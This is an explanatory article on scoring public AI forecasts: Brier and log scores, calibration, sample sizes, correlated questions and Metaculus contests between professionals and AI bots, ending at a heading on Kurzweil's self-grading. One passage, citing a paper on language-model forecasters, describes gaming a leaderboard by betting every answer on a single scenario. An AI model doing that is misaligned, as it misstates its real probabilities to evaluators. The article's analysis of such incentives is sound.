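# Scoring public predictions about AI against what happened

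## How a prediction is turned into a score

Scoring a prediction means comparing it with what happened, under set rules, and giving the result a number. Meteorologists developed most of the methods for weather forecasts, which can be checked within a day or so, and psychologists later used them to study political experts. Inventors and company heads make predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) in books and interviews, researchers make them in surveys, and amateurs make them on websites that collect probabilities from anyone who signs up. These predictions are harder to score than weather forecasts because the events are often years away, terms such as "human-level AI" have no settled meaning, and many people who predict in public give no probability.

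In forecasting, *resolution* is the decision, under stated rules, about what happened. Until then a forecast is open and has no score. If a question's terms stop making sense or nobody can check the answer, organisers sometimes have to annul it, which means withdrawing it unscored.

### Making a claim gradable

To be graded, a prediction needs a claim, a threshold that separates true from false, a deadline, and a source that settles whether it came true. Ideally it also has a probability. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, published by the forecasting website Metaculus, recommends that question writers use the psychologist Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitely whether the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" is one of the site's examples of a question that would have difficulty passing,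 because nobody has defined how to tell one kind of AI goal from another.

An interviewee might say, "AI will soon replace call-centre workers." Even someone who could see the future would have to ask how soon, in which country, how many of the workers, and whether someone who now supervises a chatbot counts as replaced. A forecaster could make the claim gradable by giving a 40% probability that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate of the number of customer service representatives employed in May 2029 will be at least 30% below its estimate for May 2025. The organisers would annul the question if the Bureau had not published a comparable figure by the end of 2030.

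Anyone can now grade the claim, but it is narrower and, strictly speaking, no longer about AI. Employment could fall by 30% because companies moved the calls abroad, and the forecaster would be right for the wrong reason. Employment could also hold steady even though chatbots took over most of the calls, if companies kept their staff for other work. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, calls cases like the first "spurious resolutions". Its example is a question on whether a government will have nationalised an AI lab by 2024, which would technically resolve as "yes" if the United States nationalised Ford to rescue its car factories, because Ford also had a self-driving research division. The 30% threshold is also a choice. The prediction would be almost sure to come true at 1% and almost sure to fail at 90%, so neither threshold would reveal much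 about the forecaster's foresight. For big themes, Metaculus suggests asking several narrow questions instead of one, so a companion question here might ask what share of calls a named company's software handles without a human.

Even ordinary words can make a prediction hard to score. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on the sale of cultured animal products in restaurants. Near the end of 2021 it was still unclear what counted as "regularly" selling something or as a "restaurant", and an arbiter had to decide. A precise rule can also give the wrong result. In another case from the same source, North Korea launched a missile before the deadline, but the question resolved "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. Rules can also have gaps. In an AI example from the question-writing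 guide, the rules don't settle whether speech recognition has beaten human transcribers if a journal article finds that it does better in some domains and worse in most others.

A prediction also needs a numerical probability. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on context, so a forecaster who says it can hardly be wrong. The confusion can also have serious consequences. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, recount how the US joint chiefs of staff put the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 at roughly a 30% chance of success and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy allegedly thought they meant a considerably higher probability.

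### The hit rate

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of graded predictions that were correct. It is often the only score available for forecasts without probabilities. It has two serious defects, one of which critics had spotted by 1884.

In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy 1996) pools the figures. Finley made 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", each for one district and one period of hours, and 96.6% were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Finley had shown some ability, since his 100 "tornado" forecasts included 28 of the 51 tornadoes, but the hit rate hid this because 2,680 of his correct forecasts were "no tornado". (Meteorologists sometimes use "hit rate" for the 28 out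 of 51 instead, as does *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre.) Someone forecasting AI can get a high hit rate the same way, for instance by predicting every January that no major government will ban AI research before December.

The hit rate's other defect is that it doesn't account for confidence. A person who says "almost certainly" and a person who says "probably" get the same mark for being right, and the same mark for being wrong. To score them differently, a grader needs each person's probabilities and a formula that uses them.

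### The Brier score and the log score

For N forecasts, write pᵢ for the probability that the forecaster gave to claim i, and xᵢ for the outcome, which is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Then:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Log score = −(1/N) Σ ln(probability given to what actually happened)

On both scores, lower is better and zero is perfect. Suppose two forecasters make the same five claims, and four come true. One gave each claim a 95% probability, and the other gave each 70%.

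| | 95% every time | 70% every time |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 80% |
| Brier, each correct claim | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Brier, the wrong claim | 0.9025 | 0.49 |
| **Average Brier score** | **0.1825** | **0.17** |
| Log, each correct claim | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Log, the wrong claim | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| **Average log score** | **0.64** | **0.53** |

The less confident forecaster wins on both. On the four correct claims the bolder one did much better, but a single miss at 95% cost more than all of that gain. Saying 50% to everything would have scored 0.25 and 0.69, so on the log score the bold forecaster, with four out of five right, only just beat a coin. Caution does not always win, however. Over a long run of such claims, the 95% forecaster would have the better Brier score if more than 82.5% of them came true. (Five claims are of course far too few to tell skill from luck.)

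Both formulas are *proper* scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. Suppose someone believes that a claim has probability p but states q. With probability p the claim comes true and the penalty is (1 − q)²; otherwise the penalty is q². The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

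The first term on the right, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on the forecast q. The second, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so stating any probability other than the one you believe makes your expected score worse. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.2725 if they say 95%. For the log score, the expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and setting its derivative with respect to q to zero also gives q = p.

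Using the plain gap between the probability and the outcome as the penalty, without squaring it, looks just as sensible but fails this test. A forecaster who believes 70% would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. Forecasters who thought one outcome more likely than the other would therefore have an incentive to claim certainty.

Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, set out to stop this sort of gaming in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a scoring scheme that would not tempt forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system". In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace the word "proper" for such scoring rules to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, and the general idea at least as far back as I. J. Good in 1952.

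A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters care about the score itself, and a prize for first place removes that incentive. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes football prediction contests in a university mathematics department. A player in third place with a few matches to go has reason to abandon honest probabilities and gamble on extreme ones. MacKay, while in the lead, submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. Another problem, which no scoring formula can fix, affects forecasts of catastrophe from AI. A forecaster who wants a good score and is asked whether the world will end this year should give the lowest probability the website allows, because if the world did end, nobody would be around to benefit from having given a higher one.

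The two scores differ mainly in how they treat extreme confidence. The Brier penalty for a false claim is 0.90 at 95% confidence and 1.00 at 99.9%. The log penalties for the same two errors are 3.0 and 6.9, and the penalty for a false claim at 100% is infinite. Some people consider the infinite penalty a flaw. MacKay replies that it is sometimes accurate, because a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome has nothing left to bet. After MacKay's department switched to log scores, some players put 100% on an outcome towards the end and finished with an infinitely bad score.

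Published Brier scores use different scales, so readers need to check the scale before comparing them. Brier added up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, "rain" and "no rain" alike, which gives a range from 0 to 2 and doubles the figures above. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, follow that convention, so a 75% forecast of something that happened scores 0.125 instead of the 0.0625 it would score in the single-outcome version. The 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues gives the two-outcome sum for a 60% forecast but prints the result as 0.16, which is half the correct value. The sign also varies. Gneiting and Raftery and MacKay treat higher scores as better, because they treat scores as rewards, although most of the more recent literature treats lower scores as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

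### Calibration and the parts of a Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which claims come true. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives claims a 70% chance, about 70% of them come true. To check calibration, a grader groups the forecasts by stated probability and counts how many in each group came true. Brier published an early table of this kind for 85 rain forecasts. He concluded that the probabilities were somewhat related to the weather but that the forecaster's scale needed adjusting.

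A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without showing which claims are more likely to come true. If five of ten claims come true, a forecaster who gave all ten a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated. So is one who gave 80% to five claims, four of which came true, and 20% to the other five, one of which came true. The second forecaster also separated the likely claims from the unlikely ones, and gets a better Brier score, 0.16 compared with 0.25.

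A formula from the 1970s, which MacKay derives, separates these two virtues. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability qₖ in a group k. Let Nₖ be the size of the group, fₖ the share of it that came true, and f the share of all N claims that came true. Then:

Brier score = f(1 − f) − (1/N) Σ Nₖ(fₖ − f)² + (1/N) Σ Nₖ(qₖ − fₖ)²

The three terms are uncertainty, resolution and reliability. Uncertainty depends only on how often the predicted events happened, and it is largest when half of them did. Resolution measures how much success rates differ between the groups. It is unrelated to the resolution of a question, and many researchers prefer to call it discrimination. Higher resolution lowers the score. Reliability measures failures of calibration, so a high value is bad despite the name.

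In the example of the ten claims, uncertainty is 0.25 for both forecasters. The one who said 80% and 20% gets 0.09 for discrimination, which accounts for the whole difference between 0.25 and 0.16. The two forecasters in the table differ only in miscalibration. Each used a single probability throughout, so neither discriminated, and uncertainty was 0.16 for both because four of five claims came true. The forecaster who said 95% was too high, with a miscalibration of (0.95 − 0.80)² = 0.0225, and the one who said 70% was too low, with a miscalibration of (0.70 − 0.80)² = 0.01.

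### Forecasts of a number

Many AI forecasts concern a quantity, such as a benchmark score, a company's revenue or the year in which something will happen. A forecaster can then give an interval and a confidence, for example "between 60 and 80, with 80% confidence". Counting how often the true value falls inside checks calibration, but a person could pass that test with eight absurdly wide intervals and two absurd misses. The interval score that Gneiting and Raftery set out charges for width as well. For an interval from l to u with confidence 1 − α, and a true value x, it is (with the sign turned so that lower is better):

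(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which x falls outside the interval, if it does)

At 80% confidence α is 0.2, so each point by which the result falls outside the interval adds 10 to the score. If the benchmark result is 75, the forecast of 60 to 80 scores 20, which is its width. If the result is 85, it scores 20 + 50 = 70. A wider forecast of 40 to 95 would score 55 in either case. The rule is proper if the forecaster leaves an equal chance of a miss at each end, in this case 10% below and 10% above.

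Narrow intervals with the right success rate can still be poor forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts at 95% confidence and compared three ways of drawing the interval, all of which captured the true value about 95% of the time. The method with the smallest average width, 3.79, scored 10.64, which was worse than the 9.55 for a method with an average width of 4.00. The narrowest method did worse because its intervals shrank to a single point exactly when the outcome was hardest to predict.

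### Baselines, and why scores do not travel

A score of 0.17 means little without a baseline, a simple rule that the forecaster ought to beat, such as "always say 50%", "nothing changes", "the trend continues" or "events happen as often as they used to". Brier gave one for his own example, in which ten forecasts of rain scored 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Meteorologists often turn the comparison into a *skill score*, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's, or about 0.55 in this case. A skill score of zero means the forecaster did no better than the baseline, and a negative one means the forecaster did worse. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is, although for the Brier version the gain from hedging fades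 as the number of independent forecasts grows.

The choice of baseline matters a lot for predictions about AI, because many of the quantities being predicted have been growing fast. If the computing power used for the largest models has doubled every year for a decade, a forecaster who predicts another doubling will score much better than a baseline of "nothing changes" just by extending the trend. A baseline of "the trend continues" is harder to beat, because doing so takes some idea of when the trend will change.

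Scores on different sets of questions are not comparable, because their baselines differ. In a town where it rains on half of all days, stating the local frequency every day earns a Brier score of 0.25. In a town where it rains on one day in ten, the same policy earns 0.09. A skilled forecaster in the first town could easily score worse than an unskilled one in the second. Dividing by the baseline does not solve this, because it also rescales the part of the score that comes from skill, and MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different tournaments. The problem is acute for AI forecasts. If one person predicts whether companies will release their next models on schedule and another predicts whether those models will pass a test that nobody has yet built, their Brier scores are almost useless for comparing the two. Timing matters too, since a forecast made a week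 before the deadline is usually easier than one made a year before.

Forecasters can be compared fairly when they answer the same questions at the same time. If their questions only partly overlap, researchers can adjust for difficulty. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes the standardised Brier score, which takes a forecaster's score on a question, subtracts the average score of everyone who answered it, and divides the result by the spread of those scores. This measures performance relative to the other forecasters, so a weak group makes anyone in it look better. It cannot be calculated for a lone author with a list of predictions for the decade, because no one else has answered the same questions.

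### From political experts to superforecasters

Meteorologists had scored their forecasts for decades before anyone scored political predictions on a large scale. Tetlock began doing so in the 1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the growth of emerging markets. Collins, in a piece also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, describes a typical question as offering three outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed.

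According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert in Tetlock's study did only slightly better than random guessing, which many later retellings describe as a "dart-throwing chimpanzee", and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes from the book that the experts were bad, but other people were worse, and the statistical models beat both. Others often quote the result as proof that experts know nothing. In 2014, Tetlock and his co-authors cautioned that the study measured how experts usually perform, not how well they could, because it had promised them anonymity and offered no prize for accuracy.

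From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran forecasting tournaments in which five university teams competed for the best Brier score on hundreds of geopolitical questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its best method of combining forecasts had a hit rate of 86.2%, meaning that 86.2% of its daily forecasts were on the right side of 50%. It also beat the simple average of a control group by 60%.

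The word *superforecaster* comes from this project and originally meant a forecaster who finished a tournament year in the top 2%. The organisers put these people into elite teams for the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they kept up their accuracy two years in a row, although sceptics had expected them to slide back towards the average, as people who have merely been lucky do. The tournament questions generally covered periods of more than a month but less than a year, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Forecasts about AI often cover five or ten years, and some of the most important ones concern events that many people think are far less than 10%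 likely.

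## How many graded forecasts a record needs

Someone who tossed a coin for each of ten yes-or-no predictions would get at least seven right 17% of the time, so seven correct out of ten is weak evidence of skill. Short records are common in AI forecasting because many predictions have deadlines years away. How much a record proves depends on how many forecasts it has, how closely related they are, and how many other people were making forecasts.

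### The margin around a hit rate

Suppose a forecaster has the same chance h of being right on every prediction, and the predictions are independent. Over n predictions the hit rate will vary around h by chance, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the variation) of √(h(1 − h)/n). About 95% of the time it will land within 1.96 standard deviations of h. For someone who is only guessing, h is 50%, and the margins are:

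| Graded forecasts | 95% margin around 50% |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 percentage points |
| 50 | ±14 |
| 100 | ±10 |
| 400 | ±5 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many forecasts. (For very short records the formula is only approximate. An exact calculation for seven out of ten gives a range of about 35% to 93% for the forecaster's true hit rate.)

The margin shows when a record is too good to be luck. It doesn't show how often a skilled forecaster would produce such a record. Statisticians call that second quantity *power*, the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Someone with a true hit rate of 60% who makes 100 forecasts will clear the ten-point margin only about half the time. Researchers usually want 80% power, and to tell this person from a guesser they would need

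n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194

graded forecasts. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 limits missed detections to 20%. For a true hit rate of 55% the number rises to about 780.

Comparing two people takes more forecasts, because luck affects both records. Distinguishing someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is right 70% of the time, with the same statistical power, takes about 356 forecasts from each if they answer different questions. Hardly anyone who makes public predictions about AI has that many. Even then, beating 50% proves little if a simple baseline would have done better.

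### How far apart two Brier scores must be

Probability scores can distinguish between forecasters who have the same hit rate. Suppose each claim in a set has an 80% chance of coming true, and one forecaster always says 80% while another always says 60%. Their hit rates will be identical, but their Brier scores will differ by 0.04 on average. After about 64 claims, that gap is twice its standard deviation. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls counting correct yes-or-no answers "an extremely inefficient procedure" for comparing forecasters.

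MacKay gives a simple limit on how much of a gap in Brier scores can be luck. Say that two forecasters give a claim probabilities q and r, and x is the outcome, 1 or 0. The difference between their penalties is

(q − x)² − (r − x)² = (q − r)(q + r − 2x)

Once the forecasts are in, only x is uncertain. If the claim's true probability is p, then x has a variance of p(1 − p), and the difference has a variance of 4(q − r)²p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is never more than ¼, that variance is at most (q − r)². Now average over N independent claims. The variance of the average difference is at most

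(1/N²) Σ (qᵢ − rᵢ)² = δ²/N

where δ is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of probabilities (square the differences, average them, take the square root). The standard deviation is therefore at most δ/√N.

The bound is useful because it doesn't require the true probabilities, which nobody ever learns. If two forecasters typically differ by 0.1 and have answered 100 questions, the standard deviation of the gap between their scores is at most 0.01. A gap of less than two standard deviations, or 0.02, proves little. With ten questions and forecasts that typically differ by 0.2, the gap would have to reach about 0.13, which is half the score a person gets by answering 50% to every question.

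Real differences in skill are often smaller than that, because the Brier score squares errors. A forecaster who is ten percentage points off on every question scores only 0.01 worse on average than one who knows the true probabilities. For events near 50%, MacKay calculates that the worse forecaster has a 16% chance of getting the better score over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. Detecting the difference with 80% power would take nearly 800 questions, and detecting a five-point error would take more than 3,000.

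MacKay applied the same reasoning to his own victory in his department's contest for the 2010 football World Cup. He won by 0.002 over 64 matches, about a tenth of the margin he considers convincing, and concluded that he was probably lucky. The ranks of the top 15 to 20 players were uncertain by three to five places either way.

### Two simulations

Simulations allow a cleaner test because their author knows the true probabilities. Nikos Bosse, who worked at Metaculus, compared a perfect forecaster with four noisy ones. In each of 1,000 runs he drew 1,000 true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1 and generated outcomes from them. The perfect forecaster reported the true probabilities. For the others, Bosse converted each probability p to log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), added random noise and converted back. A move from 94.5% to 99.5% is much larger on the log-odds scale than a move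 from 50% to 55%, as it should be, because it takes the odds from about 17 to 1 to 199 to 1.

The noisiest forecaster had an average log score of 0.581, against 0.501 for the perfect one, but still beat the perfect one in about 8% of 50-question contests. A forecaster with half as much noise, who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average, won about 24% of the time. Bosse also found that with 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, a statistical test detected the difference in fewer than half of the runs. All of these results assumed independent questions, which he noted a real tournament could not guarantee.

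Aldous asked instead who wins when hundreds of people take part. His simulated tournament has 100 questions, ten each with true probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Each contestant has a fixed error size and, on every question, states a probability that is randomly too high or too low by that amount. In one-on-one comparisons, a contestant with a ten-point error beats one with a 15-point error 78% of the time and one with a 20-point error 92% of the time.

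Aldous then entered 300 contestants, with errors spread evenly from zero to 30 points. The most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate, and the best contestants never won. This happens because the best contestants make nearly the same forecasts and so get nearly the same score, while the forecasts of less accurate contestants vary more. Most of the less accurate contestants do worse, but there are many of them, and a few happen to err towards what actually occurs on question after question. For example, if every true probability were 50%, a perfect forecaster would have a total penalty of exactly 25. Someone who said 40% or 60% at random would average 26, but would have roughly a 15% chance of a total below 25. With 300 contestants, Aldous expected the winning total to be about 23.

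As Aldous says, the result is less general than it sounds, because it depends on having some nearly perfect forecasters in the field. When he raised everyone's error by 5, 10 or 15 points, better forecasters soon became more likely to win than worse ones, although the winners still came from the top ranks less often than he thought people would guess. The model also leaves out any general tendency to forecast too high or too low. He tried a version in which half the contestants overestimated and half underestimated, and when outcomes were unbalanced, some of the biased contestants won by luck. He thought the assumption that contestants make their errors independently was a more serious problem. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

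The milder version of his result seems more relevant to AI, since it is hard to believe anybody's five-year forecasts are within a few points of the truth. The shared errors matter more. If nearly everyone underestimates progress in a given year, the most bullish forecaster will probably come first, whether or not they had good reasons.

### Why ten AI questions can be worth two

The arithmetic so far assumes that the questions are independent. But a record might contain ten questions about the same year: the top scores on five benchmarks, the revenue of two AI companies, the length of the longest software task that a model can finish, the size of the largest training run, and whether a model will win a mathematics prize. Fast progress in AI that year would raise the first nine numbers and make the prize more likely. Someone who expected fast progress would then do well on most of the questions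 by being right about one thing, the pace of progress.

The effective sample size puts a number on this. If n results each have variance s², and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The average of m independent results has a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten questions and ρ = 0.5, m is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2. Even a weak correlation can greatly widen the margin in a long record. A hundred questions with ρ = 0.1 are equivalent to about nine independent ones, so the margin around a 50% hit rate grows from ten points to about 32.

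Here ρ is the correlation between the forecaster's results, right or wrong, which can differ from the correlation between the events. Someone who bets on fast progress on every question has highly correlated results, while someone who expects benchmarks to rise quickly but revenue to disappoint will have some errors that cancel out. When two forecasters are compared, ρ is the correlation between their score differences on different questions.

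ρ is also hard to measure from one year of questions. If AI progress was fast that year, it was fast for every question, and the data don't show how the same forecaster would have scored in a slow year. A margin of error calculated in the usual way, from the variation between questions, will then be too narrow. The formula is only a guide, since it uses the same correlation for every pair of questions.

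*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that fits AI well. A hidden factor sets the chance of every event at either 25% or 75%, with equal probability. Before anyone knows which it is, the right forecast for each event is 50%. But with enough events, a forecaster who always says 50% is almost certain to lose, either to a rival who always says 75% or to one who always says 25%. Adding events makes the wrong winner look more convincing. In the AI version, the rivals are an optimist and a pessimist about the pace of progress, and one year's results will make one of them look very skilled.

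The loss is more manageable when events fall into separate groups. If 100 events form 20 groups of five, and all the events in a group turn out the same way, they are worth 20 independent events. For less regular patterns of dependence, Frongillo and colleagues prove that one method of choosing a winner works if the number of events grows with the square of the number of events to which each is closely tied. That many events is enough, but a real contest might need fewer.

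When questions are correlated, contestants can also game a ranking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 forecasting US politics for 2025 with no idea who will win the presidential election. The forecaster could pick a winner and answer every other question as though that were settled. This would score very badly half the time and very well the other half, so it has a much better chance of topping a leaderboard than honest probabilities do. The paper is about AI systems, but a person could do the same with a question such as whether AI progress will speed up.

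### Picking the best of many

A record that would be impressive for a forecaster chosen in advance can be unremarkable if the forecaster was chosen because of it. If 100 people each make ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, any particular person has about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right, but there is a 66% chance that at least one of them will. A journalist who looks back for "the person who saw it coming" will therefore usually find somebody, and so will the organiser of a survey that ranks hundreds of people on a handful of questions. AI Digest's survey ranked 421 forecasters on eleven questions.

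The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 100 people, each would need a result that luck produces less than 0.05% of the time. Ten correct forecasts out of ten would not be enough, because coin flips would produce that record about 0.1% of the time. Skilled people will often fail this test, but short records can't separate skill from luck much better when many people are compared.

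More forecasters therefore require more questions, but not proportionally more. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that the number of questions needed to reliably select a forecaster within a small distance ε of the best must grow at least as fast as log(n)/ε², where n is the number of forecasters. Going from ten forecasters to 1,000 triples that minimum, while halving ε quadruples it, so finding a good forecaster in a large group takes far fewer questions than identifying the best one.

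The problem also arises when analysts look for the causes of good forecasting. After its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasting bots, Metaculus surveyed the bots' builders and tested 33 features for a link with performance. Four were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would be expected to produce one or two, and after adjusting for the number of tests, Metaculus could not rule out that all four were false positives.

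*The copier line* examines 527 entries on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasting. If none had any real advantage over the market prices they were shown, around 13 would still appear to beat the market by chance at the usual significance threshold. In fact, 442 did worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it.

### Rare events

Some of the most important AI forecasts concern events that most people consider unlikely, such as a catastrophe or a ban on AI research. Records of such forecasts take especially long to become informative. Suppose that 20 unrelated claims each have a 5% chance of coming true. One forecaster correctly says 5% for each and another says 1%. The one who said 1% gets the better Brier score if none of the claims comes true, which happens 36% of the time. With 50 claims, this forecaster still scores better 28% of the time.

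Even if 30 such claims all turn out false, their true probability could still have been almost 10%.

The Brier score is weak at measuring skill on rare events. MacKay's bound is looser for them, since the factor 4p(1 − p) is only 0.19 at a probability of 5%, so luck moves the scores less than the bound allows. But the score gaps produced by forecasting errors shrink too. Saying 1% when the true probability is 5% adds 0.0016 to the Brier score on average, while saying 60% when it is 50% adds 0.01, about six times as much. In a record that mixes both kinds of question, the rare ones barely affect the average. The log score reverses this, penalizing the first error about twice as much as the second.

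MacKay also describes a proper scoring rule designed for earthquakes and similar events. A forecaster who gives probability q scores 1 − q, plus the natural logarithm of q (a negative number) if the event occurs. Raising a forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the score by about a tenth of a point if there is no earthquake, but makes the loss far smaller if there is one. This gives forecasters a reason to take small probabilities seriously, but it can't make up for having no earthquakes in the record.

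### Getting more from the same number of questions

The easiest improvement is to have forecasters answer the same questions at the same time and to compare them question by question. A hard question then raises both penalties and cancels out of the difference. On Aldous's set of 100 questions, a perfect forecaster's total penalty averages 16.75, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 purely from how the events turn out. If a second forecaster is off by ten percentage points on each question, the expected gap between their totals is 1. The standard deviation of that gap is about 2.7 if the two answer different sets of equal difficulty, but about 0.8 if they answer the same questions. A comparison using different sets would need roughly 11 times as many questions to be as precise.

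Comparing hit rates also takes fewer questions when both forecasters answer the same ones. The forecasters with 60% and 70% hit rates needed about 356 questions each when they answered separate sets. If they answer the same set, and exactly one of them is right on a fifth of the questions, about 155 are enough.

Without shared questions, analysts have to rely on statistical adjustments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters whose predictions the institute last collected in 2024. The institute adjusts for question difficulty and acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. Many of the 95% intervals overlap substantially, so it considers parity a better reading than a win for AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*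 (2026) reports that superforecasters themselves had raised the problem of different question sets. They also pointed out that several AI systems enter every two weeks, which gives AI many more chances of a lucky result.

Asking for probabilities and spreading questions over unrelated topics and several years both help, for the reasons already given. Repeating the contest with new questions helps in a way that adding questions to one round can't, because the winners of the first round were partly lucky and that luck doesn't carry over to the second. The Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters after a season of about nine months and, as Atanasov and Himmelstein note, more than 100 questions. Aldous's model gives some reason to doubt that one such season can identify the best forecasters. The group's continued accuracy in later seasons is stronger evidence of skill. For AI forecasts,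 a second round might also fall in a year of slow progress if the first fell in a year of fast progress.

### Metaculus's professionals against its bots

Metaculus has used most of these methods in a series of contests between its professional forecasters and AI bots. The questions cover many subjects, including petrol prices, company deliveries and the weather, so a year of rapid AI progress could not decide them all. In the spring 2026 round, ten professionals and the bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using 198 other questions, so that no bot could join the team through luck on the 99. It then combined each team's forecasts, generally by taking the median.

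The score for each question was 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the correct answer about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

| Round | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
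|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The professionals clearly won the second quarter of 2025, on 93 questions. Metaculus calculated a probability of 0.00001 that a gap that large would arise by chance between equal teams. The first four scores don't establish that the bots gained a little and then fell behind, because the intervals are so wide that, as Metaculus observes, the true figure could have been −15 the whole time. Combining the four rounds, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives about −15 with an interval of roughly −20 to −10, which is about half as wide as most of the single-round intervals.

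The bots had caught up a great deal by spring 2026, since the improvement of nearly 19 points is about four times its standard error. It is unclear whether they were still behind, because the interval includes zero and equal teams would produce a professional lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. If the true gap were 1.25 points and scores kept varying as much as they did that spring, detecting it with 80% power would take around 1,650 shared questions, or about 17 rounds of the same size. The interval was narrower in spring than in mid-2025, on almost the same number of questions, which is what MacKay's reasoning would lead us to expect if the two teams' probabilities had moved closer together.

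The professionals scored better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, a split so lopsided that a fair coin would produce it only about 1% of the time. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the two groups were close to even on average. Results for smaller subsets of the questions are even less reliable. The bots trailed by about five points on the nine multiple-choice questions and led by about three and a half on the 27 numerical ones. Metaculus advises readers not to give these results much credence.

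*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points in the next round. Two equal teams would finish at least that far apart 93.5% of the time, which implies an interval of about six points on either side. Luck could also easily explain the change since spring. Individual rankings changed more. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. Metaculus had warned in the spring that such rankings are less trustworthy than the comparison between teams, because luck is more likely to put someone in the wrong place when there are more individuals to rank.

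## Ray Kurzweil's predictions and the graders who disagreed

In 1999 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in hundreds of short statements. Many are directly about AI, such as those on computer-simulated teachers and self-driving cars. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses the book as one of its five case studies. Kurzweil gave no probabilities, so graders can only calculate a hit rate. Their figures for the 2009 predictions range from 30% to 86%. Another grader, using a different list of his predictions, got 7%.

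### Kurzweil grades himself

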